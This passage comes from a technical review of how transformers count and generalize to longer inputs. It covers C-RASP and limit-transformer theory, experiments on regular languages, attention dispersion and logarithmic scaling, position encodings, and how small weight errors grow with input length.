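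The final count then comes from the list in the model's reasoning. When Shan and colleagues set the activations at the original records to zero after the list was complete, accuracy did not change. Setting the activations at the list to zero reduced accuracy from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma.

Shan and colleagues also copied the activations of one listed item over those of the item before it. The model then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma. They interpret this as evidence of an internal counter that guides the search. But the copied activations also contain the name of the city, so the model may have continued from the record it appeared to have just listed.

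Reasoning does not remove the effect of length. If a model misses each record independently with probability $\gamma$, it finds all $N$ records with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. With a 2% chance of missing each record, the model finds all of them 90% of the time for five records and 67% of the time for twenty. Longer texts also make each search less reliable, and accuracy with reasoning fell when the count was large and the text was long.

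Written notes can identify individual items in some of these tasks but not others. A city's name identifies a record, and "part 3" identifies a group between two bars, but "40 so far" does not identify a particular *a*. Counting the letters in a word fits the same pattern, since a model can write them out one by one. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit reasoning reliably improved such counts. Text-to-speech systems also have trouble with repetition. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) reports that, for texts with six or more items, these systems exactly rendered 94% of texts with different words but only 18% of texts with a repeated word.

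Reasoning may not help even when the items are distinct. When Ait Hou and colleagues used short lists of different words, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, was 39 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. The gap was 40 points for Qwen2.5-32B. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in training.

### Does counting capacity predict work on long tasks?

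Dai and Fan suggest that counting is a measure of a more general ability they call task modeling, which means maintaining a summary that changes at every step and isn't written in any single part of the text. An AI agent working for hours might need this ability even if it never has to count anything.

Their main evidence is a correlation between counting capacity and the task horizon, a measure from the evaluation organization METR of how long a task a model can complete. Across 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.83. It was still 0.74 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.87) after they controlled for an index of general capability. The result remained significant after they corrected for having screened 66 benchmarks.

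Capacity may still add little to a prediction of the horizon. Adding it to the capability index raised the explained variance in models from held-out companies from 81% to 90%, but the uncertainty interval for the gain included zero. Model size could be another common cause of capacity and the horizon. It correlates with capacity at 0.69 among models whose sizes are public, but most models with a METR score have no published size. Within the Claude Opus line, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes over four releases while capacity stayed near 600. The later Opus models, whose capacity is much lower, had no METR score.

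Dai and Fan also tested models on tracking four objects through a series of swaps. Without reasoning, the number of swaps a model could follow correlated with its counting capacity at 0.66 across 22 models, but at only 0.31 with Anthropic's five excluded. Reasoning improved tracking in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, because the swaps are written down and a model can go through them again. Agents usually have such records too, so it is less clear why a limit on counting identical items should restrict them.

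Two experiments come closer to testing a shared mechanism. In Gemma 4 26B, the edit that transferred a count, made to the last few items, also worked on swap histories. It moved answers towards the object locations in the other history in 28% to 59% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% for a control edit. When the model could reason, it went back over the swaps and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases.

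In the other experiment, two models had to count while doing a second task. Following a chain of links reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity by a third in all five scans. No second task affected Gemini 3.7 Flash clearly more than a control text of the same length did. Such interference can arise without a shared ability for long tasks, and Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. A direct test would be to train a model to count further and check whether it then completes longer tasks.

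## Which counting tasks carry over from short inputs to long ones?

Researchers can test whether a small transformer applies what it learned on short inputs to longer ones by training it on strings up to a fixed length and testing it on longer strings. The outcome depends heavily on the task. Transformers that have learned MAJORITY on short strings can still solve it on longer ones, but those that have learned PARITY fail. Outside researchers cannot draw such conclusions from the counting limits of commercial models, because they do not know which lists those models saw in training.

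In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers are likely to generalize to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a version of the programming language RASP with tight limits on how a program can use positions. The conjecture fitted the experiments, but Huang and colleagues point out that nobody had proved it. They add that RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

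### An idealized learner

Huang and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for a learning procedure that is much more thorough than real training. For each context size $n$, the procedure is given the correct output for every possible input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest.

The complexity measure, or regularizer, adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits of precision, and the sizes of the weights. It also includes the term

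$$\sum_{\text{heads}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| p_1^{T} K^{T} Q\, p_j \right|^2 ,$$

where $p_j$ is the learned vector for position $j$, and $K$ and $Q$ are a head's key and query matrices. Each product is the part of an attention score that comes from positions alone. A model trained on 50 tokens never sees two tokens that are 80 positions apart, so the training data cannot correct an accidental preference for that distance. The penalty removes such preferences. The width of the network carries no penalty, because a model with a separate vector for each position needs more dimensions as the context grows.

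The theorem concerns the sequence of transformers $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$ that the learner picks as $n$ increases. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. A single "limit transformer" computes the task at every length, using positions only in restricted ways.
2. The complexity of the chosen transformers stays below some fixed value, and there is a number $N_0$ such that every $T_n$ with $n > N_0$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$.

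A limit transformer is a mathematical construct that is not trained in practice. An ordinary transformer of fixed width and precision can distinguish only a limited number of positions, so no single one can use learned positions at every length. A limit transformer can use positions in two ways. Its position vectors repeat with a fixed period, which lets it tell odd positions from even ones. Its heads can also favour tokens at a particular distance back, such as the previous token, within a fixed maximum.

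The proof works because a cap on complexity leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm first fails at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

### How large is large enough?

Suppose one rule accepts a string if $n_a \ge n_b$, and another accepts it if $1.01\,n_a \ge n_b$. The shortest strings on which they disagree have 100 *a*'s and 101 *b*'s. A learner that has seen every string of up to 200 letters cannot tell the rules apart, so it picks the first because that rule takes fewer bits to write down. If the second is correct, the guarantee cannot begin before $n = 402$, when the training strings reach length 201.

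The theorem shows that $N_0$ exists but gives no way to calculate it, so it gives no firm prediction about a model trained to length 50, even for a task as simple as MAJORITY.

This result also doesn't rule out that the learner could generalize from $n/2$ to $n$ on a task that no limit transformer computes. Huang and colleagues prove failure only when the test length may grow much faster than the training length. In that setting, every such task has some schedule of training and test lengths on which the learner fails infinitely often.

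### From programs to predictions

Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language whose programs count earlier positions and compare the counts, because writing a program is easier than constructing a limit transformer. They prove that every C-RASP program has a matching limit transformer, even if the language is extended so that programs can test whether a position is even, for example, or look at the previous token. If a program uses none of these additions, as with MAJORITY and Dyck-1, the guarantee also covers transformers without position encodings.

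Position information lets a program solve some tasks that look like PARITY. For example, it can recognize strings of *a*'s of even length by checking that there are no other letters and that the last position is even. But in a string that mixes 0s and 1s, the position doesn't determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so such programs still can't compute PARITY.

To show that no limit transformer computes a task, Huang and colleagues cut the input in half and ask how much information must pass from the first half to the second. A limit transformer sorts the earlier positions into a fixed number of groups and passes on only the size and sum of each group. Those sizes and sums take a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A count of up to 1,000, for example, takes about ten bits. Copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 binary digits requires all 1,000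 bits, so no limit transformer can copy strings of every length. None can add numbers of every length either, because adding zero to a number means copying it.

### Trained to length 50, tested to length 150

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers that they trained from scratch on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They chose each model's size and other settings partly by its performance on lengths 51 to 100, so lengths 101 to 150 were the real test of generalization.

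| Task | Program without positions | Program with positions |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | yes | yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | yes | yes |
| Three interleaved MAJORITY problems | none found | yes |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | no | yes |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | no | no |
| PARITY | no | no |
| Binary addition | no | no |

The results matched the table. Models with learned position encodings generalized on the tasks marked "yes" in the last column, and models without position encodings generalized on those marked "yes" in the middle column.

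The researchers also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. They found programs for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. The models with learned positions generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position, so guessing would have scored close to zero.

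The tests included versions of Dyck-1 with nesting limited to 2, 3, 4 and 12 levels, and the models generalized on all of them. Dyck-1 itself was not among the 17, because its brackets can nest to any depth and no fixed number of states can keep track of them.

One of the four failures is on a surprisingly simple task. Given a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *e*, the model must decide whether the last letter other than *e* is a *b*. It therefore has to find the most recent *a* or *b*, however many *e*'s follow it, and total counts do not show which letter came last.

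Older measures of difficulty predict these results less well. Dot-depth, a standard measure, is 12 for brackets nested 12 deep but only 2 for the task with *e*'s. Circuit complexity is no better a predictor. Addition is in AC⁰, a class of problems that excludes MAJORITY, yet transformers generalize on MAJORITY and not on addition.

### An algorithm that sorts the regular languages

Huang and colleagues had to find a program or a proof of impossibility for each language separately. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, which gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program without positions. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states of the machine that recognizes the language.

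The language $(ab)^*$, which consists of the empty string, *ab*, *abab* and so on, illustrates the algebra. The algebra groups pieces of text by their effect on what may follow, so *aba* belongs with *a*. This language has only six different effects: those of the empty string, *a*, *b*, *ab*, *ba* and any piece that makes the string permanently invalid, such as *aa*. The algorithm tries to tell these effects apart with a series of whole-number counters.

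1. The first counter adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b*. It separates *a* from *b*, and both from the empty string, *ab* and *ba*, which all give 0.
2. The second counter goes up when a letter arrives at the wrong value of the first, such as an *a* when the first counter is already at 1. It singles out the invalid pieces. It also separates *ab* from *ba*, because they are valid at different values of the first counter.
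3. The third counter records whether there has been any letter at all, which separates *ab* from the empty string.

The three counters distinguish all six effects, so $(ab)^*$ is in C-RASP. Each counter may depend on the ones before it, as a C-RASP program may count positions where an earlier comparison holds. Mathematicians call this combination a wreath product.

The algorithm keeps adding counters as long as each new one distinguishes effects that the earlier ones do not. It uses only counters that return to the same value whenever the machine returns to the same state. Any other counter drifts further from zero each time the machine repeats a cycle, so as strings get longer, comparisons using it eventually give the same result every time, as they do for PARITY. If no remaining counter helps and some effects still cannot be distinguished, the language has no C-RASP program.

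### Why two similar languages part

Yang and colleagues trained transformers on two similar-looking languages, $(ab+bbaa)^*$ and $(ab+aabb)^*$. Strings in the first consist of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* in any order, and strings in the second consist of *ab* and *aabb*. The models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on strings of up to 150. They generalized on the first language but not on the second.

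The test in their paper is simple enough to apply by hand. Let $D$ be the number of *a*'s so far minus the number of *b*'s.

| Language | Current unfinished block | $D$ | Letters that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab+bbaa)^*$ | *a* | 1 | *b* |
| | *b* | −1 | *b* |
| | *bb* | −2 | *a* |
| | *bba* | −1 | *a* |
| $(ab+aabb)^*$ | *a* | 1 | *a* or *b* |
| | *aa* | 2 | *b* |
| | *aab* | 1 | *b* |

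In the first language, $D$ does not distinguish *b* from *bba*, so the program uses a second counter, $N$. This is the number of positions where $D = -2$ minus the number of positions that hold an *a* and where $D = 0$. In a valid string, $N$ is 0 after *b*, rises to 1 at *bb*, stays there at *bba* and returns to 0 at the end of the block. The first invalid letter always pushes $D$ outside the range from −2 to 1 or $N$ outside the range from 0 to 1, and a third counter can record this. The program accepts if there has been no violation and $D$ is 0.

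In the second language, $D$ has the same value after *a* as after *aab*, and no further counter can tell them apart. Adding a *b* completes the block in both cases. A useful counter always has the same value at the end of a block, and this *b* changes it by the same amount in both cases, so its value before the *b* must also have been the same. The argument applies to every counter in turn, including those that depend on earlier ones.

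But *a* and *aab* are not interchangeable, because only *a* can be followed by another *a*. For any C-RASP program, there is a run of complete blocks long enough that the program gives the same output whether *aabb* or *aababb* comes next, although only *aabb* is valid. If *a* is an opening bracket and *b* a closing one, the program does not distinguish an outer pair containing one inner pair from an outer pair containing two.

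A language can also fail because it has no useful first counter. In $(ab+bba)^*$, a useful counter with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ must return to its starting value after each block, so $w_a + w_b = 0$ and $w_a + 2w_b = 0$. These equations force both weights to be zero, so the counter never changes.

Yang and colleagues tested the classification on 125 regular languages, again training on strings of up to 50 letters and testing on strings of up to 500. The models had no position encodings and had to output the machine's state after each letter. They stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP but failed soon beyond it on the others. Neither ten times as much training data nor training to length 200 on 50 more complex languages changed this.

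The results are stronger evidence about failure than about success. For each language, the researchers chose the model settings that worked best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect on short strings. Even with this help, the models failed to generalize on languages outside C-RASP. For languages inside it, the experiment shows that training can find a solution that generalizes, but not that an ordinary training run usually will.

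### Why nobody can calculate the training length in general

If two C-RASP programs compute different things, there is a shortest string on which they disagree. To identify the right program in every case among those up to a certain size, a learner must see strings as long as the longest such shortest string for any pair of them.

If an algorithm could compute this length, or any upper limit on it, we could decide whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that limit. We could then also decide whether a program accepts at least one string, but no algorithm can do this for all C-RASP programs, even at depth 2. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* therefore concludes that the required length grows faster than any computable function of program size.

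This describes the worst case. For each program size, the required length is still finite, and many tasks need only short strings. Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found bounds for programs of depth 1. For MAJORITY, the bound is the square of the largest constant the learner's programs may contain.

The required length also has a calculable bound for C-RASP₊, the fragment that can express fixed thresholds but not MAJORITY. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long. For example, "at least 1,000 *a*'s" and "at least 1,001 *a*'s" agree on every string shorter than 1,000 letters, but either number takes only ten binary digits to write. Each extra digit doubles the range of possible thresholds, and so doubles the length of the strings needed to tell them apart.

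### Long strings with short descriptions

The number of strings grows exponentially with their length. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of up to 1,000 letters over a two-letter alphabet, so an exponential bound on length means a doubly exponential number of training examples.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, show that a learner needs far fewer examples. They compress repeated parts of a string, so that a thousand *a*'s become one *a* and the number 1,000 in binary. If two programs in C-RASP₊ disagree, they disagree on some string whose compressed form is only polynomially long in the size of the programs. The same holds for programs of depth 1, which include MAJORITY. There are only exponentially many such compressed strings, so exponentially many examples are enough.

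The strings can still be exponentially long, and the model has to read them in full. The examples must also include the strings that distinguish one program from another, which a random sample could easily miss.

The result may explain an apparent exception to the theory. The language of strings with an even number of *a*'s and at most $k$ of them has a C-RASP program for every $k$, since the program can check whether the count is exactly 0, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$. Yet Zetzsche and colleagues note that transformers fail to generalize on it even at $k = 50$.

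The program for $k = 50$ has to cover 26 cases, and its size grows in proportion to $k$ or faster, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in $k$. Testing for more than $k$ *a*'s takes a single comparison with a constant, and the bound is only polynomial in $k$. In experiments, transformers generalized much better on this threshold task than on the restricted version of PARITY. The bounds are consistent with this difference but do not prove it, because they give a sufficient number of examples, and fewer might be enough.

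By the same reasoning, reporting exact counts should be harder to carry over to long inputs than testing a threshold. If every number is a separate token, a program that reports counts up to $k$ needs a separate case for each count.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give a bound for learning C-RASP programs, but they assume that training and test strings come from the same distribution, so the bound does not cover strings longer than those in training.

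### How far real training differs

Gradient descent does not train on every short input, does not always fit its data perfectly and does not minimize the theorem's complexity measure. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary training still has a similar bias against preferences for particular distances. In wide networks, random position vectors have products close to zero, so most accidental preferences of this kind start small, and nothing in training tends to enlarge them. This makes the theorem's penalty on such preferences plausible, but it does not extend the proof to gradient descent.

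The transformers in the theorem are idealized too. They can use an exact step function, and they multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which avoids some of the numerical problems that real networks have on long inputs. The theorem covers transformers with learned position encodings or no position encodings, but not those with rotary encodings.

The prediction that tasks outside C-RASP will not carry over to long inputs rests mainly on experiments, and these do not all agree. Yang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Li and Cotterell (2025), who found that transformers fail to generalize even on some languages inside C-RASP. Li and Cotterell tested only three languages of the kind in dispute, and they trained models to label whole strings as valid or invalid. Yang and colleagues instead trained models to track the machine's state at every step, which gives much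 more information about each string. Whether a task carries over may therefore depend on the training signal as well as the task.

Yang and colleagues left out pretrained language models because their abilities depend on the wording of the prompt and on their training data. They cite work by Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) suggesting that the limits of C-RASP ultimately also apply to pretrained models, but nobody has tested this systematically for regular languages. A pretrained model may have seen a task at many lengths during training, in which case success on a long input is not evidence of length generalization.

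### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. The model can read the earlier tokens as it writes each new one, which in theory lets a transformer carry out any computation that a computer can. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* how much of this power remains if the model must also generalize to chains longer than those in its training data.

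Written steps can help with PARITY, which C-RASP cannot express without them. For the input 1101, which contains three 1s, a C-RASP program can write "even, odd, even, odd" and stop, because it has then written one more word than there are 1s. The last word is the answer. At each step, the program only has to compare the number of words with the number of 1s and look at the previous word.

But Kraus and colleagues prove that if the model writes with a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee covers only problems in TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems if their gates can test whether most of their inputs are true. Transformers without a chain of thought are also limited to TC⁰. PARITY is in TC⁰, but evaluating nested logical formulas probably is not. As in the original theorem, models are certain to fail outside the class only for some combinations of training and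 test lengths.

Two operations are obstacles to more general reasoning: copying arbitrary strings, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times, as in the task with *e*'s. Kraus and colleagues get around both by writing the steps differently.

Each memory cell has its own unique token, a signpost, so the model can find the cell by matching the token instead of by position. The model also records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0, and the text records a change to 1, a change back to 0 and another change to 1. With two upward changes and one downward, the cell now holds 1. The model can work this out by comparing the two counts, without finding the latest entry.

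With these two devices, transformers can learn to simulate any computer program and generalize to longer runs, at least under an idealized learner like that of Huang and colleagues. The proof uses C*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP that can check whether two symbols from an unlimited set match. The number of signposts has to grow with the problem, but a real model's vocabulary is fixed. If the signposts were spelled out in digits, the set of symbols would be fixed again and the TC⁰ limit would return.

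A signpost next to each item would also give a model the landmarks that a list of identical items lacks.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to write out their reasoning on PARITY, logical formulas and the reordering of objects, but this reasoning did not carry over to longer problems. Signposts and records of changes made it carry over better. Adding them to the prompt, for instance as program comments that noted each change to a variable, also helped pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

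## What breaks inside a trained counter when the input gets longer?

A trained network can fail on inputs longer than those it saw in training, even when a C-RASP program exists for the task. The weights are the same for short and long inputs, so the failure must come from something that changes with length. As the input grows, each token's share of attention shrinks, positions and counts leave the range seen in training, and errors that were once harmless grow. The network may also have learned a method that works only on short inputs.

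### Attention spreads over more tokens

Suppose one relevant token has an attention score $\delta$ higher than each of the other $n-1$ tokens. Softmax gives it the weight

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+n-1}.$$

For a gap of $\delta = 5$, the weight on the right token is 0.60 at 100 tokens and 0.015 at 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, the head still ranks the right token first, but 98.5% of the weight in its average goes to other tokens.

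Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this dispersion and prove that softmax attention cannot avoid it. If $\delta$ is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores over $n$ tokens, no token's attention weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. When the set of possible input vectors is finite, the scores stay within fixed bounds at any text length, so this limit falls towards zero as $n$ grows, and larger model parameters only delay the fall.

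To see the effect in practice, they trained a small network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Without retraining the network, they then multiplied all the attention scores by a factor above 1 whenever the attention was too spread out. This sharpened the attention but raised accuracy only to 57.7% at 1,024 items and 14.0% at 16,384. The sharpening has to be moderate because a wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and a head that attended only to the top-scoring item would choose it.

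A counter has to collect evidence from many tokens, so longer inputs affect it differently. The tokens it counts may still have the same attention weight as each other, but the irrelevant tokens together take a larger share of the attention as the input grows. This is how five *a*'s among 10,000 other letters came to look like fewer than five.

### Scaling scores by the logarithm of length

Chiang and Cholak's remedy for dilution was to multiply attention scores by $\log n$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, adds a learned factor $s$ for each head, which changes the weight of the relevant token to

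$$\frac{n^{s\delta}}{n^{s\delta}+n-1}.$$

As the text grows, this weight approaches 1 if the gap $\delta$ is greater than $1/s$ and 0 if it is smaller. With $s = 0.43$, that threshold is about 2.3.

| Tokens | Weight at a gap of 5, ordinary softmax | Weight with scaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.9996 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.99997 |

When Nakanishi let a language model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens, the learned values closely followed the same logarithmic rule. Models trained with logarithmic scaling predicted text well up to about ten times their training length, while the standard model deteriorated. Nakanishi had also slowed the rotary encoding's rotations for the longer texts in both kinds of model.

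The benefit depends on test inputs being longer than training inputs. When Chiang and Cholak trained translation models on sentences of up to 20 tokens, scaling significantly improved the translation of longer sentences. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

Scaling also helps some tasks far more than others. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, at 32,000 tokens, scaling raised a language model's accuracy from 4% to 97% on finding one of several similar facts, but only from 5% to 18% on tracking variables through a text.

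The same scaling can harm a head that should average evenly. Equal scores stay equal under any multiplier, but a trained head's scores are rarely exactly equal. Suppose a head for MAJORITY gives each *a* a score 0.1 higher than each *b*. With ordinary softmax, an *a* gets 1.105 times the weight of a *b* at every length, so the head's threshold is 47.5% *a*'s instead of 50%. If the scores are multiplied by $\ln n$, the ratio becomes $n^{0.1}$, which is 1.58 at 100 tokens and 2.51 at 10,000. At the longer length, the head's output would indicate a majority of *a*'s in a text with 29% *a*'s.

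Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, argue for this reason that each head needs its own scaling. They measure how many tokens a head effectively attends to with $1/\sum_j \alpha_j^2$, which is $n$ for even attention over $n$ tokens and 1 for attention to a single token. In Llama-3-8B, one first-layer head attends to a few hundred tokens, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head near the end of the network stays at one or two tokens as the text gets longer. A counting head that averages over the whole text resembles the first-layer head, so a multiplier suited to the later head could ruin it.

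The repair trains a scaling rule and a set of rotation speeds for each head and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. After training on only 100 texts, Llama-3-8B scored 52 on a collection of long-context tests at 64,000 tokens, eight times its original limit. With YaRN, a common method that adjusts all heads alike, it scored 13. In a smaller model, using one scaling rule for all heads instead of one per head reduced the score from 15.8 to 10.0.

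The logarithm is not always the right multiplier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive it for a simplified model in which weaker scaling makes all tokens' representations alike and stronger scaling stops tokens from exchanging information. But Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the best multiplier depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. Different assumptions about these tokens give scaling laws ranging from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$.

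When attention is perfectly even, its output varies less as the input gets longer. This shrinking variance can reveal a token's position, but it also gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. The typical fluctuations in an average of independent values are eight times smaller with 1,024 tokens than with 16. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) reports that layer normalization directly after attention significantly improves performance on longer inputs but only partly corrects this shift in inputs. Its experiments used a single layer with one head.

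### Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar counts

A model trained to count to 50 has never had to output "51", and it may never have received position 51 either. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tried to remove both obstacles to see whether a model could then keep counting. They trained transformers of one, two and four layers on sequences with up to 50 items and tested them on sequences with 51 to 100 items. At every position, the model had to output the count so far.

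During training they shifted the position numbers by a random amount, so that the model also used the later positions. Teaching it the order of the number tokens was harder. Adding the list "1, 2, 3" and so on up to 100 to the training data taught models to recite it, but their accuracy on counts above 50 remained zero. Two other designs worked better:

- **Helper symbol:** the model counts one symbol up to 100 in training and another only up to 50, then has to count the second symbol further.
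- **Shifted start:** each sequence opens with a number, such as 10, and the model continues with 11, 12 and so on. It learns number tokens up to 100 without ever counting more than 50 items.

They also tested counting modulo 10 and selective counting, in which the model counts ten different symbols separately. No symbol occurs more than ten times in the selective task, so only the sequence length is new. The table gives the best accuracy that four-layer models reached on the longer sequences across five runs.

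| Model | Helper symbol | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | 100% | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Transformer, sine waves | 72% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, learned absolute | 69% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, rotary | 100% | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| Transformer, one number per position | 100% | 84% | 12% | 98% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
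| S4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Mamba | 77% | 98% | 17% | 97% |
| RWKV-v6 | 100% | 94% | 13% | 100% |

No position encoding works for every kind of counting. In the modulo task, all the tokens are identical, and models with rotary encodings or no position encoding failed even at the training length. This agrees with the proof that attention over identical tokens gives identical outputs. In the shifted-start task, the opening number differs from the items and can serve as a boundary token.

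Rotary encodings did worst on selective counting. A head for this task should attend to matching symbols wherever they are, but rotary encodings make its attention scores depend on distance. Chang and Bisk found that the score between the same two symbols varied more with position in the rotary model than in the others. They suspect the model cannot easily unlearn a preference for recent tokens, though they leave other explanations open.

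The rotary model scored 99% on the shifted-start task but failed on sequences four times the training length, so the 99% score does not show that it learned to add one indefinitely. Randomly shifting the positions makes the position numbers familiar, but counts above 50 and distances of more than 50 tokens are still new to the model.

The LSTM, an older type of network, reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, so it can add one at each step. A single-layer LSTM scored perfectly on every task. S4, Mamba and RWKV also carry a state forward, but they update it with simpler operations that allow faster training. Chang and Bisk suggest that this simplification makes them worse at counting.

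### Why relative positions carry over better

Relative encodings have a clearer advantage when the answer is always at the same distance. In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, the rotary model declined slowly and the absolute model collapsed. Both kinds of model had fitted the training texts, so the researchers looked at which of the many possible solutions training had produced.

In the rotary models, all the keys shared a direction. The queries also shared a direction, rotated from that of the keys by roughly the angle that corresponds to the target distance. The token at that distance therefore matches the query best, however long the text is. For targets two or three places before the last token, the shared direction made up 80% to 86% of the squared size of the queries and keys, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Attention peaked at the right distance in every run and at every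 length.

The absolute models instead learned to attend to a fixed position. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, attention settled near position 14, counting from zero. The target is the second-to-last token, which is at position 14 in a 16-token text, the longest length in training, but at position 46 in a 48-token text. Singh and colleagues point to an existing fix, which assigns random position numbers during training so that every position vector gets trained.

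They prove that aligning the shared directions gives the target distance the highest possible average score. They observed, but did not prove, that gradient descent finds this arrangement, and they saw the same result in a transformer with two layers and four heads. Relative position alone is also not enough. ALiBi, an encoding that lowers a token's score steadily with distance, reached about 97% when the target was the token before the last, but only 11% to 13% when the target was one place further back.

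The explanation does not extend directly to counting, because a counter must attend to tokens at every distance. A rule for looking back a fixed number of positions helps with copying but interferes with selective counting.

### Small errors grow with length

Even when a network uses the right method, its weights may be too imprecise for long inputs. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) measure the precision required using the probability that a network with every weight drawn at random from a fixed range is correct on all inputs of length $n$. The faster this probability falls with $n$, the more precisely training has to set the weights.

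In transformers with one layer, one head and logarithmically scaled scores, the probability does not shrink with length when the task is to report the first symbol. For MAJORITY, it falls as $1/(n \log n)$, because the cut-off must lie between two neighbouring counts whose shares differ by only $1/n$. The extra factor of $\log n$ probably comes from the scaling, which magnifies any difference between the two symbols' scores. For PARITY, the probability is zero once the input is longer than the width of the MLP plus one.

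The main experiment tests INDEX, a lookup task rather than a counting task. The input is a string of 0s and 1s followed by a number $k$, and the network must return the symbol at position $k$. The probability of a solution that works at length $n$ falls as $1/n^3$, so a solution for inputs ten times longer is about a thousand times rarer.

The formula for the attention scores shows why. The score of the token $\Delta$ places after position $k$, minus the score of the token at $k$, is

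$$\Delta\,(2\chi k^2 + \ell k + \phi) + \Delta^2(\chi k + \delta),$$

where $\chi$, $\ell$, $\phi$ and $\delta$ are combinations of weights. The difference should be negative for every $\Delta$ other than zero. This works if $\delta$ is negative and the other three are zero, but training leaves small errors in them. Suppose that $\delta = -1$ and the only error is $\chi = 0.0001$. At $k = 50$, the right position still has the highest score. At $k = 400$, the error in the first bracket has grown from 0.5 to 32, and the highest score is about 17 places too far along.

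To stop this growth, Zhu and Chiang made one change to the architecture, limiting the part of the query that depends on $k$ where it multiplies the squared position of a token. This removes the error proportional to $k^2$ and leaves the one proportional to $k$, so the probability of a correct network falls only as $1/n$. They trained both versions on strings of up to 51 symbols, from the same initial weights and on the same data. At length 511, average accuracy over 20 runs was 60% without the limit and about 85% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

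Among 100 trained networks of the original design, those with smaller errors in $\chi$ and $\ell$ tended to do better on long strings. The repair and this correlation are good evidence that growing errors cause the failures on INDEX. The probability of correct weights is a less reliable guide to other tasks. Adding sinusoidal positions to the MAJORITY model makes correct weights much rarer, but the model was slightly more accurate at length 511 with the positions (87.5%) than without them (82.6%).

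Counting by regression has a similar weakness, because training fixes the norms that determine its range. The model built from Shaffy and colleagues' formula for texts of up to 100 characters would output 198 for a text of 200 spaces.

### Two algorithms with the same training accuracy

Training can also produce different methods from the same data. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. The models had one head per layer and no position encodings, and differed only in their random initial weights. All of them sorted 16 numbers perfectly.

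The researchers then removed the second attention layer. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. The models that needed both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, but those that relied on one layer failed.

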